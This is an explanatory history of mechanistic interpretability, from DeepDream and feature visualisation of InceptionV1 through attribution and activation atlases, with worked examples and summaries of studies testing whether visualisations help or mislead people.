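# The history of mechanistic interpretability from DeepDream and Distill to the Transformer Circuits papers, 2016 to 2024

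## What the field studies and the terms its history needs

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its output. Researchers examine the network's individual units and the numbers that connect them, and try to describe the procedure the network follows in terms a person can check. They often compare this to reverse engineering software, in which a programmer works out what a program does from its compiled machine code alone. The field began with pictures that Google engineers made from image classifiers in 2015, took its present shape in a series of articles in the online journal *Distill* starting in 2020, and turned to language models in 2021. Chris Olah, who worked on it at Google, OpenAI and then Anthropic, coined the name, which others have since used more broadly.

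### Layers, neurons and weights

A neural network is a very large formula, arranged in layers. Each layer consists of simple units, the neurons, and each neuron puts out one number, its activation. To get that number, the computer multiplies each activation from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and replaces a negative total by zero. The last step has the name ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. A neuron with inputs x₁, x₂ and so on therefore has the activation

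a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b).

The earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Some networks use another nonlinear function in place of ReLU, but they need one of some kind, because without it any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

Most of the early history concerns one network, InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues described in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). It takes a 224-by-224-pixel colour image and returns a probability for each of 1,000 categories, some as similar as the Siberian husky and the Eskimo dog. It has 22 layers with weights and about 6.8 million weights in all. Seven copies together won the 2014 ImageNet image-recognition contest, with the correct category missing from their five best guesses for 6.67 per cent of the images. A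 single copy, given one crop of each image, missed the correct category for about 10 per cent.

A convolutional network such as InceptionV1 applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so a wheel detector works wherever the wheel is. The layer called mixed4c has 512 such detectors, each applied at 14 × 14 positions, which makes 100,352 activations for a single photograph. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) used "neuron" for a detector at one position and "channel" for the detector across all positions. Later authors mostly call the channel a "neuron". Counted that way, InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons, according to Olah's 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (convolutional neural networks).

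### Training, and why the result is hard to read

Nobody sets the weights by hand. Engineers start from random values, feed in labelled photographs (ImageNet supplied about 1.2 million for training) and compute a number, the loss, that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Calculus then yields, for every weight at once, the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Each weight w takes a small step against its slope,

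w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent, and the engineers repeat it over the whole collection of photographs many times.

In the usual account of a trained image network, which Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka gave in *Inceptionism* (2015), neurons in the first layers respond to edges and corners, those in the middle to shapes such as a door or a leaf, and those near the end to whole buildings or trees. The engineers specified none of this. The loss depends only on the labels, but Cammarata, Goh and colleagues noted in *Curve Detectors* (2020) that training on those labels produced neurons that respond to curves.

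A language model is trained the same way, on text instead of photographs. Engineers split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the network to give a probability for each token that might come next. The label is the token that actually came next. To produce text, the computer picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Nearly all the language models in this history are transformers, a design that passes information between positions in the text as well as from layer to layer.

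Anyone who has a trained network's file can read every weight and record every activation. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with biological brains, whose workings nobody can measure, replicate or alter so completely. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) pointed out that even a full wiring diagram of a brain would show only which cells connect, not whether a connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly. Researchers can read both directly from an artificial network's weights.

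A trained network's file contains its weights but no labels for what its neurons represent. A programmer who wrote an image classifier by hand would give its variables names like "is_wheel", but a network's neurons have only numbers and long lists of weights to other neurons. Neuron 409 in layer 4b of InceptionV1 appears to respond to dog heads, which Olah's team had to find out by experiment.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) worked out the software comparison in detail. The weights correspond to the compiled program, the network's architecture to the processor that runs it, the activations to the computer's memory, and a neuron (or a combination of neurons) to a variable. The comparison is imperfect because most compiled programs started as source code that somebody wrote with named variables, whereas nobody wrote the network.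 There may therefore be no readable version to recover, or only one that covers part of what the network does. Much of the later argument about the field is about how large that part is.

### A car neuron, worked through

Here is an invented case. One layer of a classifier has a neuron that responds to wheels and another that responds to windows, and a neuron in the next layer takes input from both. The weight from the wheel neuron is 2, the weight from the window neuron is 1, and the bias is −2. A photograph of a car gives the wheel neuron an activation of 1.5 and the window neuron an activation of 2, so the later neuron has the activation

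max(0, 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 2 − 2) = 3.

Other inputs, and two experiments on the same photograph, give other values:

| Input | Wheel | Window | Total | Car neuron |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Bicycle | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| House front | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Car, wheel neuron silenced | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Car, window neuron silenced | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Someone who knows the weights can fill in the bicycle row without running the network on an image of a bicycle. They can also predict that an image of a glass office block would wrongly activate the car neuron, even with no wheels in the image, if it pushed the window neuron above 2.

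The example is modeled on a real neuron. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a car neuron in layer mixed4c of InceptionV1 that window detectors excite in the upper part of its field and wheel detectors excite in the lower part. Position matters in this neuron because each connection in a convolutional layer can be a small grid of weights, one for each relative position, whereas each connection in the invented example is a single number.

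A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of wheels. The glossary of *Zoom In* defines it more simply as a scalar function of the input, which assigns one number to each possible image. Olah and his co-authors also claimed that features correspond to directions in the network.

A *direction* is a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer. The two activations for the car photograph can be plotted as the point (1.5, 2) on a plane with one axis for each neuron. The wheel neuron is the direction (1, 0) and the window neuron is (0, 1). The car neuron's weights give the direction (2, 1), and the photograph scores 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 2 = 5 along it before the bias is subtracted. Researchers talk about directions because a feature may not have its own neuron. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such a neuron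 is called *polysemantic*, and where these neurons are common, a feature like "car" may exist only as a direction across several of them.

Olah conceded in 2022 that "feature" is hard to define satisfactorily. Defining features as things people can put into words excludes anything a network represents that people do not understand. If any function of the input counts, "car or cat" is as much a feature as "car". He preferred to define features as the independent units into which a layer's activations decompose, and Bereska and Gavves (2024) adopted much the same wording in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*. This definition assumes that activations do decompose into such units, which only experiments can establish.

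A *circuit* is a set of features and the weights between them. The wheel, window and car neurons, with the weights 2 and 1, form a very small circuit. If the nodes are directions instead of single neurons, the weight between direction n₁ in one layer and direction n₂ in the next is n₁Wn₂ᵀ, where W is the table of all weights between the two layers. For example, the direction (1, 1), which is wheels and windows in equal parts, connects to the car neuron with weight 2 + 1 = 3.

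*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines a circuit more strictly, as the *minimal* part of the network responsible for a given task. Meeting this definition requires much more evidence, because researchers must also show that the rest of the network does not matter to the task. Neurons in real networks have a few large incoming weights and many small ones, and Voss and her colleagues admitted that they did not know how much the small ones matter.

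*Ablation* means disabling part of a network to see what changes, as in the last two rows of the table. It tests whether a neuron affects the output, since a neuron may be active for every photograph of a car and still contribute nothing to the label. In his 2020 talk, Olah reported that removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks from InceptionV1 made it misclassify animals that faced right.

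### Reverse engineering and highlighted pixels

A more familiar way of explaining a classifier starts from a single decision and asks which pixels led to it. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave a simple method for this, the saliency map. Let S(I) be the network's score for some category on image I. Close to one particular image I₀, the score behaves almost like a weighted sum of the pixels,

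S(I) ≈ gᵀI + b, with g = ∂S/∂I at I₀,

and the map shows each pixel as bright as its entry in g is large. Bright pixels are those where a small change would move the score most. One backward pass through the network produces the map, and nobody has to understand the layers in between. The maps carry real information, too. The three Oxford researchers used them to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet contest, with a network that had trained only on labels, and had an error rate of 46.4 per cent against the winner's 29.9.

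But the approximation holds only near I₀. Suppose the wheel and window activations in the invented example were the input. For the car photograph, the slopes are 2 and 1, so a saliency map would show the wheels twice as bright as the windows. For the house front, the map would be blank because the total is negative, where ReLU is flat and both slopes are 0. The neuron's formula applies to every image and includes the threshold of 2, which neither map shows.

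Olah's general argument for reverse engineering is that nobody can understand a network by going through its inputs, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels, whereas its weights are a finite description of everything it does. An obvious objection is that the largest language models already had hundreds of billions of weights when he wrote. Olah answered that a compiled operating system is also enormous and that engineers often manage to understand one eventually, though he warned readers not to expect short explanations. His answer relies on the comparison with software where it is weakest, since people designed the operating system, while training produces a network's weights.

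Bereska and Gavves class saliency maps as *attributional* methods. They distinguish these from *behavioural* methods, which compare only inputs and outputs, and from *concept-based* methods, which probe a network's internal activations for high-level concepts such as honesty. Mechanistic work differs from all three in aiming to specify the whole computation, from the smallest parts up.

In 2020 Olah described the work as two steps, understanding every neuron and then understanding the weights that connect them. He estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons quite well. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists three steps: decomposing the network into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the descriptions. Finding the parts had become a separate problem because not every neuron turned out to have a single meaning.

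### The main steps by date

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, credits Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to understand how neural networks work internally. Amodei is Olah's colleague and admits that what he saw inside the companies shaped his view, but the dates support his account, at least for the early years.

- June 2015: Alexander Mordvintsev, Chris Olah and Mike Tyka at Google published *Inceptionism*, and in July they released the code as *DeepDream*.
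- March 2017: Olah and Shan Carter, both at Google, launched the journal *Distill*.
- November 2017: Olah, Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert at Google published *Feature Visualization*, on images that show what single neurons respond to.
- March 2018: Olah, Arvind Satyanarayan and colleagues joined such images to attribution in Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018).
- March 2019: Carter and colleagues at Google and OpenAI mapped whole layers in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*.
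- March 2020: Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI opened the Circuits series in *Distill* with *Zoom In*.
- 2021: Olah and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and *Distill* stopped publishing.
- December 2021: Nelson Elhage, Neel Nanda, Catherine Olsson, Olah and colleagues at Anthropic published a mathematical description of small transformers.
- March 2022: Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic tied learning from context to induction heads, transformer components that continue repeated patterns.
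- September 2022: Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed in toy networks how a layer can store more features than it has neurons.
- November 2022: Kevin Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research traced a circuit in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model, that completes a sentence with the right name.
- January 2023: Nanda, by then independent, and colleagues worked out how a small transformer does modular addition.
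- September and October 2023: Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues at EleutherAI and elsewhere, then Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, extracted features from small language models with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions.
- May and June 2024: Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, and Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI applied them to GPT-4.

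## Drawing what neurons respond to, 2009 to 2017

A neuron in a network's first layer takes its input directly from the pixels, so researchers can display its weights as a small picture. In networks trained on photographs, these pictures often show an edge at some angle. This doesn't work from the second layer on, where the weights apply to the outputs of other neurons. For these later layers, researchers can use feature visualisation, which makes an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. Feature visualisation supplied much of the early evidence about what the neurons in image classifiers respond to, but researchers still disagree about how far to trust it.

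### The first synthetic images

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the technique at the University of Montreal and called it activation maximisation. They first considered simply looking up the images in the dataset that activate a neuron most. But somebody then has to decide how many to look at and work out what they have in common, and often only part of each image matters. So they searched over all possible images instead. If h(x) is the neuron's activation on image x, they looked for

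x* = arg max h(x), among images with ‖x‖ = ρ,

where ‖x‖ measures the overall size of the pixel values. Fixing it stops the search from raising the activation just by making the pixels more extreme.

The search is training turned around, in that the weights stay fixed and the computer adjusts the pixels to raise the activation, starting from random values:

x ← x + η · ∂h/∂x.

After each step, the method rescales the image to size ρ. The Montreal networks had three layers and worked on handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels or on 12 × 12 patches of photographs. For a given neuron, nine random starting images mostly led to the same pattern. This surprised the researchers, because a neuron's response can peak at many different images. The result suggested that one picture might be enough to characterise a neuron, but this did not hold for larger networks.

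Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to an ImageNet classifier in the paper that introduced saliency maps. They maximised S(I) − λ‖I‖², the score for a whole category minus a penalty on large pixel values. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues later called the results only "slightly discernible" in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015).

Another approach stayed closer to real photographs. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) picked one activation, set the others in its layer to zero and ran the layers backwards to the pixels. The resulting projection showed the parts of the photograph that had produced the activation. They did this for the nine photographs that activated each channel most. For one channel, the nine seemed to have nothing in common until the projections showed grass in the background of each. They also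 checked the projections by sliding a grey square across the photographs. The activation fell sharply when the square covered the region shown in the projection.

They also used their pictures to improve the best-known ImageNet classifier of the time. They saw that its first-layer detectors picked up little medium-sized detail, and that applying those detectors at every fourth pixel caused artefacts in the second layer. They made the detectors smaller and applied them at every second pixel, and the new network classified ImageNet more accurately.

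Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, used optimisation on a whole layer. They recorded its activations for a photograph and then searched for other images that gave nearly the same ones. Since many very unnatural images would do, they added a penalty called total variation,

Σ ((xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ)² + (xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ)²)^(β/2),

which grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth patches. A penalty or constraint that pushes the image towards something natural is a *regulariser*, and most later progress came from finding better ones.

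Yosinski and colleagues combined four constraints on synthetic images. They shrank all pixel values, blurred the image, and blacked out pixels that were faint or that contributed little to the activation. They tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four that gave recognisable images. They also released a program that displayed every activation live from a webcam. One channel responded to the faces of people, cats and lions, although ImageNet has no category for faces. The nine photographs that most activated another channel all showed dogs, but the channel also responded to flowers on a blanket. Its synthetic images partly showed the flowers, so they revealed a response that someone who looked only at the nine photographs would have missed.

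### DeepDream

In May 2015, Alexander Mordvintsev woke from a nightmare and, at two in the morning, tried an experiment he had been thinking about for some time, as he later told Bailey (2019) in *DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years*. He wanted a classifier to add fine detail to a photograph, but the detail it added wasn't what he expected. In June, he and his colleagues published the technique in *Inceptionism*.

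DeepDream starts from a photograph and a choice of layer. The computer runs the photograph through the network, changes the pixels to increase whatever is already active in that layer, and repeats this on the result. The quantity it increases is the sum of the squared activations, Σa², and the square matters because the slope of a² is

∂(a²)/∂x = 2a · ∂a/∂x.

Each neuron's influence on the image is therefore proportional to its current activation. Suppose a cloud gives a bird neuron an activation of 2 and a tower neuron 0.1. If both are equally sensitive to pixel changes, the bird neuron changes the image 20 times as strongly. The cloud becomes more like a bird, which raises the bird neuron's activation and strengthens its effect on the next step, until a detailed bird appears. Low layers produce strokes and ornaments, while high layers produce animals or buildings. Mordvintsev and his colleagues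 also zoomed in a little after each round and fed the output back in, which produced an endless stream of new scenes, even from random noise.

Many of the pictures were full of dogs. Mordvintsev explained that 120 of ImageNet's categories are dog breeds. A network trained on MIT's collection of photographs of places tended to produce architecture and landscapes instead. The pictures reflected what the network had learned from its data, but a DeepDream image mixes so many neurons that nobody could tell from it what any one of them did. On 1 July Mordvintsev and colleagues released the code and suggested the tag #deepdream. Bailey recalled that the images filled social media for about a month.

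*Inceptionism* also reported a result more relevant to interpretability. Mordvintsev and his colleagues made images for single categories, constraining neighbouring pixels to be correlated as they are in photographs. The images for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells, but always with a muscular arm attached. The researchers inferred that the network had not separated the object from the person lifting it, perhaps because its training images never showed a dumbbell alone, and suggested that visualisation could help correct such mistakes. Their inference is plausible and a good example of what the method is for. But the images show only that adding an arm raises the network's score for "dumbbell". Finding out how the network would classify a dumbbell without an arm would take photographs of such dumbbells, which they did not report testing.

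### The method of 2017

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert combined these pieces into a general method and applied it to every channel of InceptionV1. The first choice is what to maximise. The activation of channel z at position (x, y) in a layer is written a[x, y, z], and the network's score for category k is written Sₖ.

| Objective | Quantity to maximise |
| --- | --- |
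| Neuron | a[x, y, z] at one position |
| Channel | a[x, y, z] over all positions |
| Layer (DeepDream) | a[x, y, z]² over all positions and channels |
| Class score | Sₖ |
| Class probability | exp(Sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ) |

Most of their images use the channel objective. For categories, they got better images by optimising the score than by optimising the probability. The usual explanation, which Simonyan and his colleagues had given in 2013, is that the search can raise the probability of category k by lowering the scores of the other categories, without drawing anything like category k. The three thought it might simply be harder to optimise through the last formula.

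Gradient ascent on any of these objectives, with no further constraint, produces an image full of fine-grained noise that activates the neuron very strongly. The noise seems closely related to *adversarial examples*, images with tiny changes that make a classifier give the wrong label. Nobody fully understood its cause, but part of it appears to be that many layers skip positions or keep only the largest activation in each small region, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradients. Yosinski and colleagues hypothesized instead that the noise came from unequal activations in the first layer, where they had measured averages of 90 for detectors of the coarsest edges and 5.4 for detectors of the finest. A later neuron that uses both would need larger weights from the fine detectors, and since gradients pass back through the same weights, each step would change fine detail too much.

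Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert sorted the remedies into three families:

- *Frequency penalisation* attacks the noise directly, through total variation or by blurring the image at each step. It also removes genuine fine detail such as edges.
- *Transformation robustness* shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly at random before each step. A pattern that works only when every pixel is exactly in place no longer helps, whereas a dog's snout still activates the neuron after moving a few pixels.
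- *Learned priors* use a second model, trained on real images, to keep the result realistic. These give the most photographic pictures, but it may be unclear which parts come from the network under study and which from the second model.

Stronger regularisation makes the method more like searching the dataset for images that activate the neuron, which brings back the problem optimisation was meant to solve. Dog eyes nearly always occur with dog faces, so photographs alone may not show which of the two a neuron responds to. Optimisation can in principle separate them, but a prior that strongly favours realistic dogs will add the face even if the neuron responds only to the eyes.

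Their own main contribution was to change the variables of the search. Any image is a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and the Fourier transform gives the strength of each. In photographs the coarse waves are much stronger. Let the strength of wave f be z = s·c, where s is its typical strength in photographs, and let the computer adjust c instead of the pixels. By the chain rule, the slope with respect to c is s times the slope with respect to z, and a change in c changes z by a further factor of s. One step of plain gradient ascent therefore changes the wave by

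Δz = η · s² · ∂h/∂z.

If a fine wave is typically a tenth as strong as a coarse one, the search changes it a hundredth as fast for the same slope. The three treated colours in a similar way, because the red, green and blue values of a pixel are also correlated. These adjustments change the route the search takes, but not which image has the highest activation. The three could not tell whether the adjustments only sped up the search or also led it to different peaks, but the pictures looked much better. The standard recipe combined the adjustments with transformation robustness. It ran for 2,560 steps, and before each one it randomly shifted the image by up to 16 and then 8 pixels, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and rescaled it by up to 5 per cent.

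One picture may still show only one of the things that activate a neuron. The remedy was to optimise several images together and reward them for being different. For each image, the computer builds a table G, whose entry for channels i and j is

Gᵢⱼ = Σ a[x, y, i] · a[x, y, j], summed over all positions,

so the table records which channels are active in the same places, wherever those places are. Researchers already used such tables to describe artistic style. The diversity term is minus the sum, over all pairs of images, of the cosine similarity between their tables, and the computer maximises it along with the activation.

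The diversity term changed the interpretation of a neuron in layer mixed4a. A single optimised image showed two eyes and downward-curving edges, like the top of a dog's head. With the term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the neuron seemed to respond mainly to fur. Photographs from the dataset, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur, broadly confirmed this. The term can also introduce unrelated features, such as stray eyes, because they make the images differ.

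### Cats, foxes and cars

The diverse images for unit 55 in layer mixed4e showed cats, foxes and car bodies. *Feature Visualization* described such neurons as "strange mixtures of ideas" and concluded that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network.

Researchers could also study directions, which are combinations of neurons, but the evidence on whether these were as interpretable as single neurons was mixed. Christian Szegedy and others reported in 2013 that random directions seemed as meaningful as single neurons, whereas David Bau, Bolei Zhou and others found in 2017 that single neurons were interpretable more often. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons. They also showed that directions could be added together, for example by maximising a "black and white" neuron and a "mosaic" neuron at once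 to produce a black-and-white mosaic.

Single neurons should be no easier to interpret than random combinations if directions had no structure, and no neuron should respond to both cats and cars if every feature had its own neuron. The three admitted that they had almost no idea how to choose meaningful directions, or whether particularly meaningful ones existed. In 2022, Anthropic researchers proposed that mixed neurons result from superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons.

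### Whether the images help people

None of this work measured whether people could learn from the images what a neuron does. The researchers judged that themselves and kept the regularisers whose results looked clearest to them. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues at the University of Tübingen ran the first controlled test in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). They showed people two photographs, one that activated a channel of InceptionV1 strongly and one that activated it weakly, and asked which was the strong one. As a guide, participants saw either synthetic images, made by the 2017 method for the highest and lowest activations, or photographs from the two extremes.

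In the first experiment, with ten participants, people chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthetic images and 92 per cent with photographs. They were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without reference images, they scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In a second experiment, with 23 participants under the same conditions, the scores were 72 per cent with synthetic images and 91 per cent with photographs, and experts did no better than lay people. Channels that looked especially clear gave only slightly better results than random ones, so hand-picking the published pictures had probably not misled readers.

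The synthetic images were clearly informative, but photographs were more informative and easier to produce. One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage, since the participants had to judge other photographs. Borowski and colleagues answered that the goal is to explain how a network handles natural images. Another limitation of their test is that if a neuron responds to dog eyes, someone who believes it responds to whole dog faces will still choose the right photograph nearly every time. The test therefore hardly examined the main argument for optimisation, which was that it separates what causes a neuron to respond from what merely occurs alongside the cause.

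The group's next experiment did. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and covered part of it with a square of 90 × 90 pixels. In one copy the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to say which copy still activated the channel more. The researchers recruited 323 people online and compared five kinds of reference images, with 50 people for each:

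| Reference images | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic | 67% (68% in the abstract) |
| Photographs, photographs and synthetic images together, or photographs blurred except for the key patch | 66–67% |

Synthetic images helped, but no more than the alternatives. A simple rule such as "choose the copy where the main object is still visible" scored 63 per cent without any reference images.

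This is evidence against the claimed advantage of optimised images, but the result may be due as much to the task. Even the blurred photographs, which pointed participants to the patch that mattered most, did not help more. Two of the researchers, who had designed the experiment, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants. Results also varied greatly between channels, with most near chance and a few very high. Many of these channels probably have no simple description that nine pictures could convey, in which case the problem is partly the choice to explain single channels.

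### Networks that produce misleading images

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether the images could be plainly wrong. They built a neuron that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualisation shows a doughnut. The trick uses an existing feather neuron F, an existing doughnut neuron D, and a small added classifier E that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for the kind of image that appears during optimisation. The wiring amounts to

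A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E)),

with k very large. For a photograph, E is 1, the first term vanishes and A equals F. During optimisation E is 0, the second term vanishes and A equals D. With this circuit on every neuron in InceptionV1's last layer, they could shuffle all the visualisations or replace them with the Mona Lisa, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. A second method, which needed no classifier, gave all 512 channels in a layer of another network nearly the same visualisation and left accuracy unchanged. It exploited the fact that optimised images usually produce far higher activations than any photograph.

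Both tricks require someone to tamper with the network. They show that feature visualisation can't be relied on to audit a model whose developer might want to hide something, but nobody had tampered with the networks that Olah's team studied. Geirhos and colleagues used a different test for ordinary networks. They made synthetic images for InceptionV1's categories and compared the activations these produced in each layer with those from photographs of the same category. They scored similarity on a scale where two photographs of the same category score 1 and photographs of different categories score 0. The synthetic images scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the network and higher only in the last third. In those earlier layers, a synthetic image of a cat was no more similar to a photograph of a cat than a photograph of a pizza was.

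They concluded that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. That conclusion goes further than the experiment, which covered only images optimised for whole categories in the last layer. Such an image can be odd in many ways that affect earlier layers but not later ones, and the result does not show that an image optimised for a curve detector in an early layer misrepresents it. Still, the network also processed optimised and natural images differently in middle layers that supposedly respond to parts of objects, where a faithful picture of a cat should have activated some of the same channels as a real cat.

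They also proved a more general result. Suppose someone knows the images that give a neuron its highest and lowest activations, 1 and 0, and wants to predict its activation on a new image. Two neurons can have identical visualisations even if one responds at nearly 1 to almost every other image and the other at nearly 0. Therefore, no method of predicting activations from the visualisations can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than always guessing 0.5. The theorem holds for neural networks in general, but experiments are needed to find out how often training produces neurons whose visualisations are this uninformative.

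### One kind of evidence among several

The 2017 article acknowledged that "By itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and it used photographs from the dataset to check what the optimised images suggested, as with the fur neuron. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and his colleagues used feature visualisation for a narrower purpose. An image optimised for one of their neurons shows curves, which they took as evidence that curves cause the neuron to activate. They used artificial test images to show that it responds to curves of many sizes and colours, and classified photographs at different levels of activation to show that it responds to little else. These two experiments would probably have exposed a misleading visualisation.

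Geirhos and colleagues reached a similar position. They recommended using the images to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always alongside other methods. The Tübingen results are harder to reconcile with this position, because participants who saw both photographs and synthetic images did no better than those who saw only photographs. But those participants spent less than ten seconds on each answer and could not run experiments, whereas Olah's team could test a guess about a neuron against its weights.

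## From single neurons to whole layers, and the doubts about both, 2018 to 2019

A feature visualisation suggests what activates a neuron, but it doesn't show whether the neuron was active for a given photograph or affected the label. Olah, Satyanarayan and their colleagues addressed both questions in Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* in March 2018. A year later, activation atlases extended the approach from single photographs to everything a layer commonly represents. During this period, other researchers published experiments that cast doubt on attribution, the importance of single neurons, and whether image classifiers use the features people see in the pictures.

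### The cube of activations

When InceptionV1 processes a photograph, the activations in each layer form a cube. Two axes give the position in the image and the third gives the channel, so a column along the third axis holds every channel's activation at one position.

A *semantic dictionary* makes a column readable by sorting its channels by activation and showing each channel's feature visualisation next to its activation value. For a photograph of a Labrador, some of the top entries looked like floppy ears, dog snouts and fur. The Google team preferred pictures to words because InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors, which differ in the length and droop of the ear, and a single label would hide those differences.

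To estimate how much a neuron contributed to the output, the team multiplied its activation a by the slope of the category's score S:

attribution = a · ∂S/∂a.

Suppose a layer has two positions and two channels, one for floppy ears and one for fur. Each unit of floppy-ear activation raises the Labrador score by 0.5, and each unit of fur activation raises it by 0.1.

| Position | Floppy ear | Fur | Sum |
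| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Back | 0 × 0.5 = 0 | 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Fur has the highest activation, but the floppy ear contributes twice as much. The sums on the right make a saliency map over positions but don't show which detector mattered at each one. The sums at the bottom rank the detectors and leave out position. S can also be the activation of a neuron in a later hidden layer. The same calculation then estimates which earlier detectors contributed to it.

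The 100,352 activations in mixed4c are far too many to inspect, so the team reduced them with *non-negative matrix factorisation*. They arranged the cube as a table A, with a row for each position and a column for each channel, and had the computer find two smaller tables without negative entries whose product is close to it:

A ≈ WH.

Each row of H is a group of channels in fixed proportions, and the matching column of W gives the group's strength at each position. With six groups, W and H together have only 4,248 entries. Allowing negative entries would have given a closer fit, but the team found the non-negative groups more independent and more meaningful. Each photograph needs its own groups. Researchers later used sparse autoencoders to look for directions that hold across all inputs.

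One of the team's doubts about attribution was that the result may depend on the order in which contributions are counted. The invented car neuron from earlier, max(0, 2 × wheel + window − 2), shows the problem. Its activation for the car photograph is 3. Silencing the wheel neuron first lowers it by 3, leaving nothing for the window neuron to account for. Silencing the window neuron first lowers it by 2, leaving only 1 for the wheel neuron. Multiplying each input neuron's activation by its slope gives 3 for the wheels and 2 for the windows, which adds up to more than the car neuron's activation. The team thought attribution was sound between adjacent layers, where the relation is "essentially linear", and in their experience it was also more consistent for high-level features than for pixels. The order matters in the car example only because of the bias and the ReLU, but a path through many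 layers passes through many of both.

### Activation atlases

Shan Carter and colleagues wanted an overview of a whole layer. Showing every neuron separately would not give one, they argued in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, any more than the 26 letters of the alphabet show which words English has. They built an atlas in four steps:

1. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded one column of activations from each, at a random position away from the edges.
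2. An algorithm called UMAP placed the million columns on a flat map, with similar ones close together.
3. They laid a grid over the map, averaged the columns in each square, and made an image for each average v. The image maximised (h·v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖‖v‖)ⁿ, where h is the column of activations that the image produces. This rewards activations in the same proportions as v more than activations that are merely large.
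4. They labelled each square with the category it supported most, using the average attribution of its columns.

Across the atlas of mixed4c, the images changed from animal heads to fur, then to legs, bare ground, beaches and open water. Sand and water were separate there, but in mixed5b, a layer near the output, they shared one region that supported the label "sandbar".

The group also used the atlases to predict how adding an object to a photograph would change its classification. To compare two categories, they arranged the atlas images by how much more each supported one category than the other. One image favouring "scuba diver" over "snorkel" showed something round, shiny and metallic, and it also strongly supported "steam locomotive". The network was apparently using locomotive features to recognise air tanks. The group pasted a similar object into a photograph of a snorkeller to test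 whether the classification would shift towards "scuba diver". In another comparison, an image favouring "great white shark" over "grey whale" looked like the stitching on a baseball, which resembles white teeth in a pink mouth. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the label to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". Noodles favoured "wok" over "frying pan", but adding them to a photograph of a frying pan had a weaker effect.

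The group also tested ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 photographs. The patches produced the intended label in about two in five photographs, and in about half when the group chose the best corner and size. The group also compared the patches with random noise, to check that they did more than cover the original object. This is better evidence than the pictures alone, because nobody would expect a baseball to turn a whale into a shark without some knowledge of the network. But the group had picked comparisons that looked promising, tested only one network, and used photographs from its training set. They also noted that patches designed by optimisation work far more reliably.

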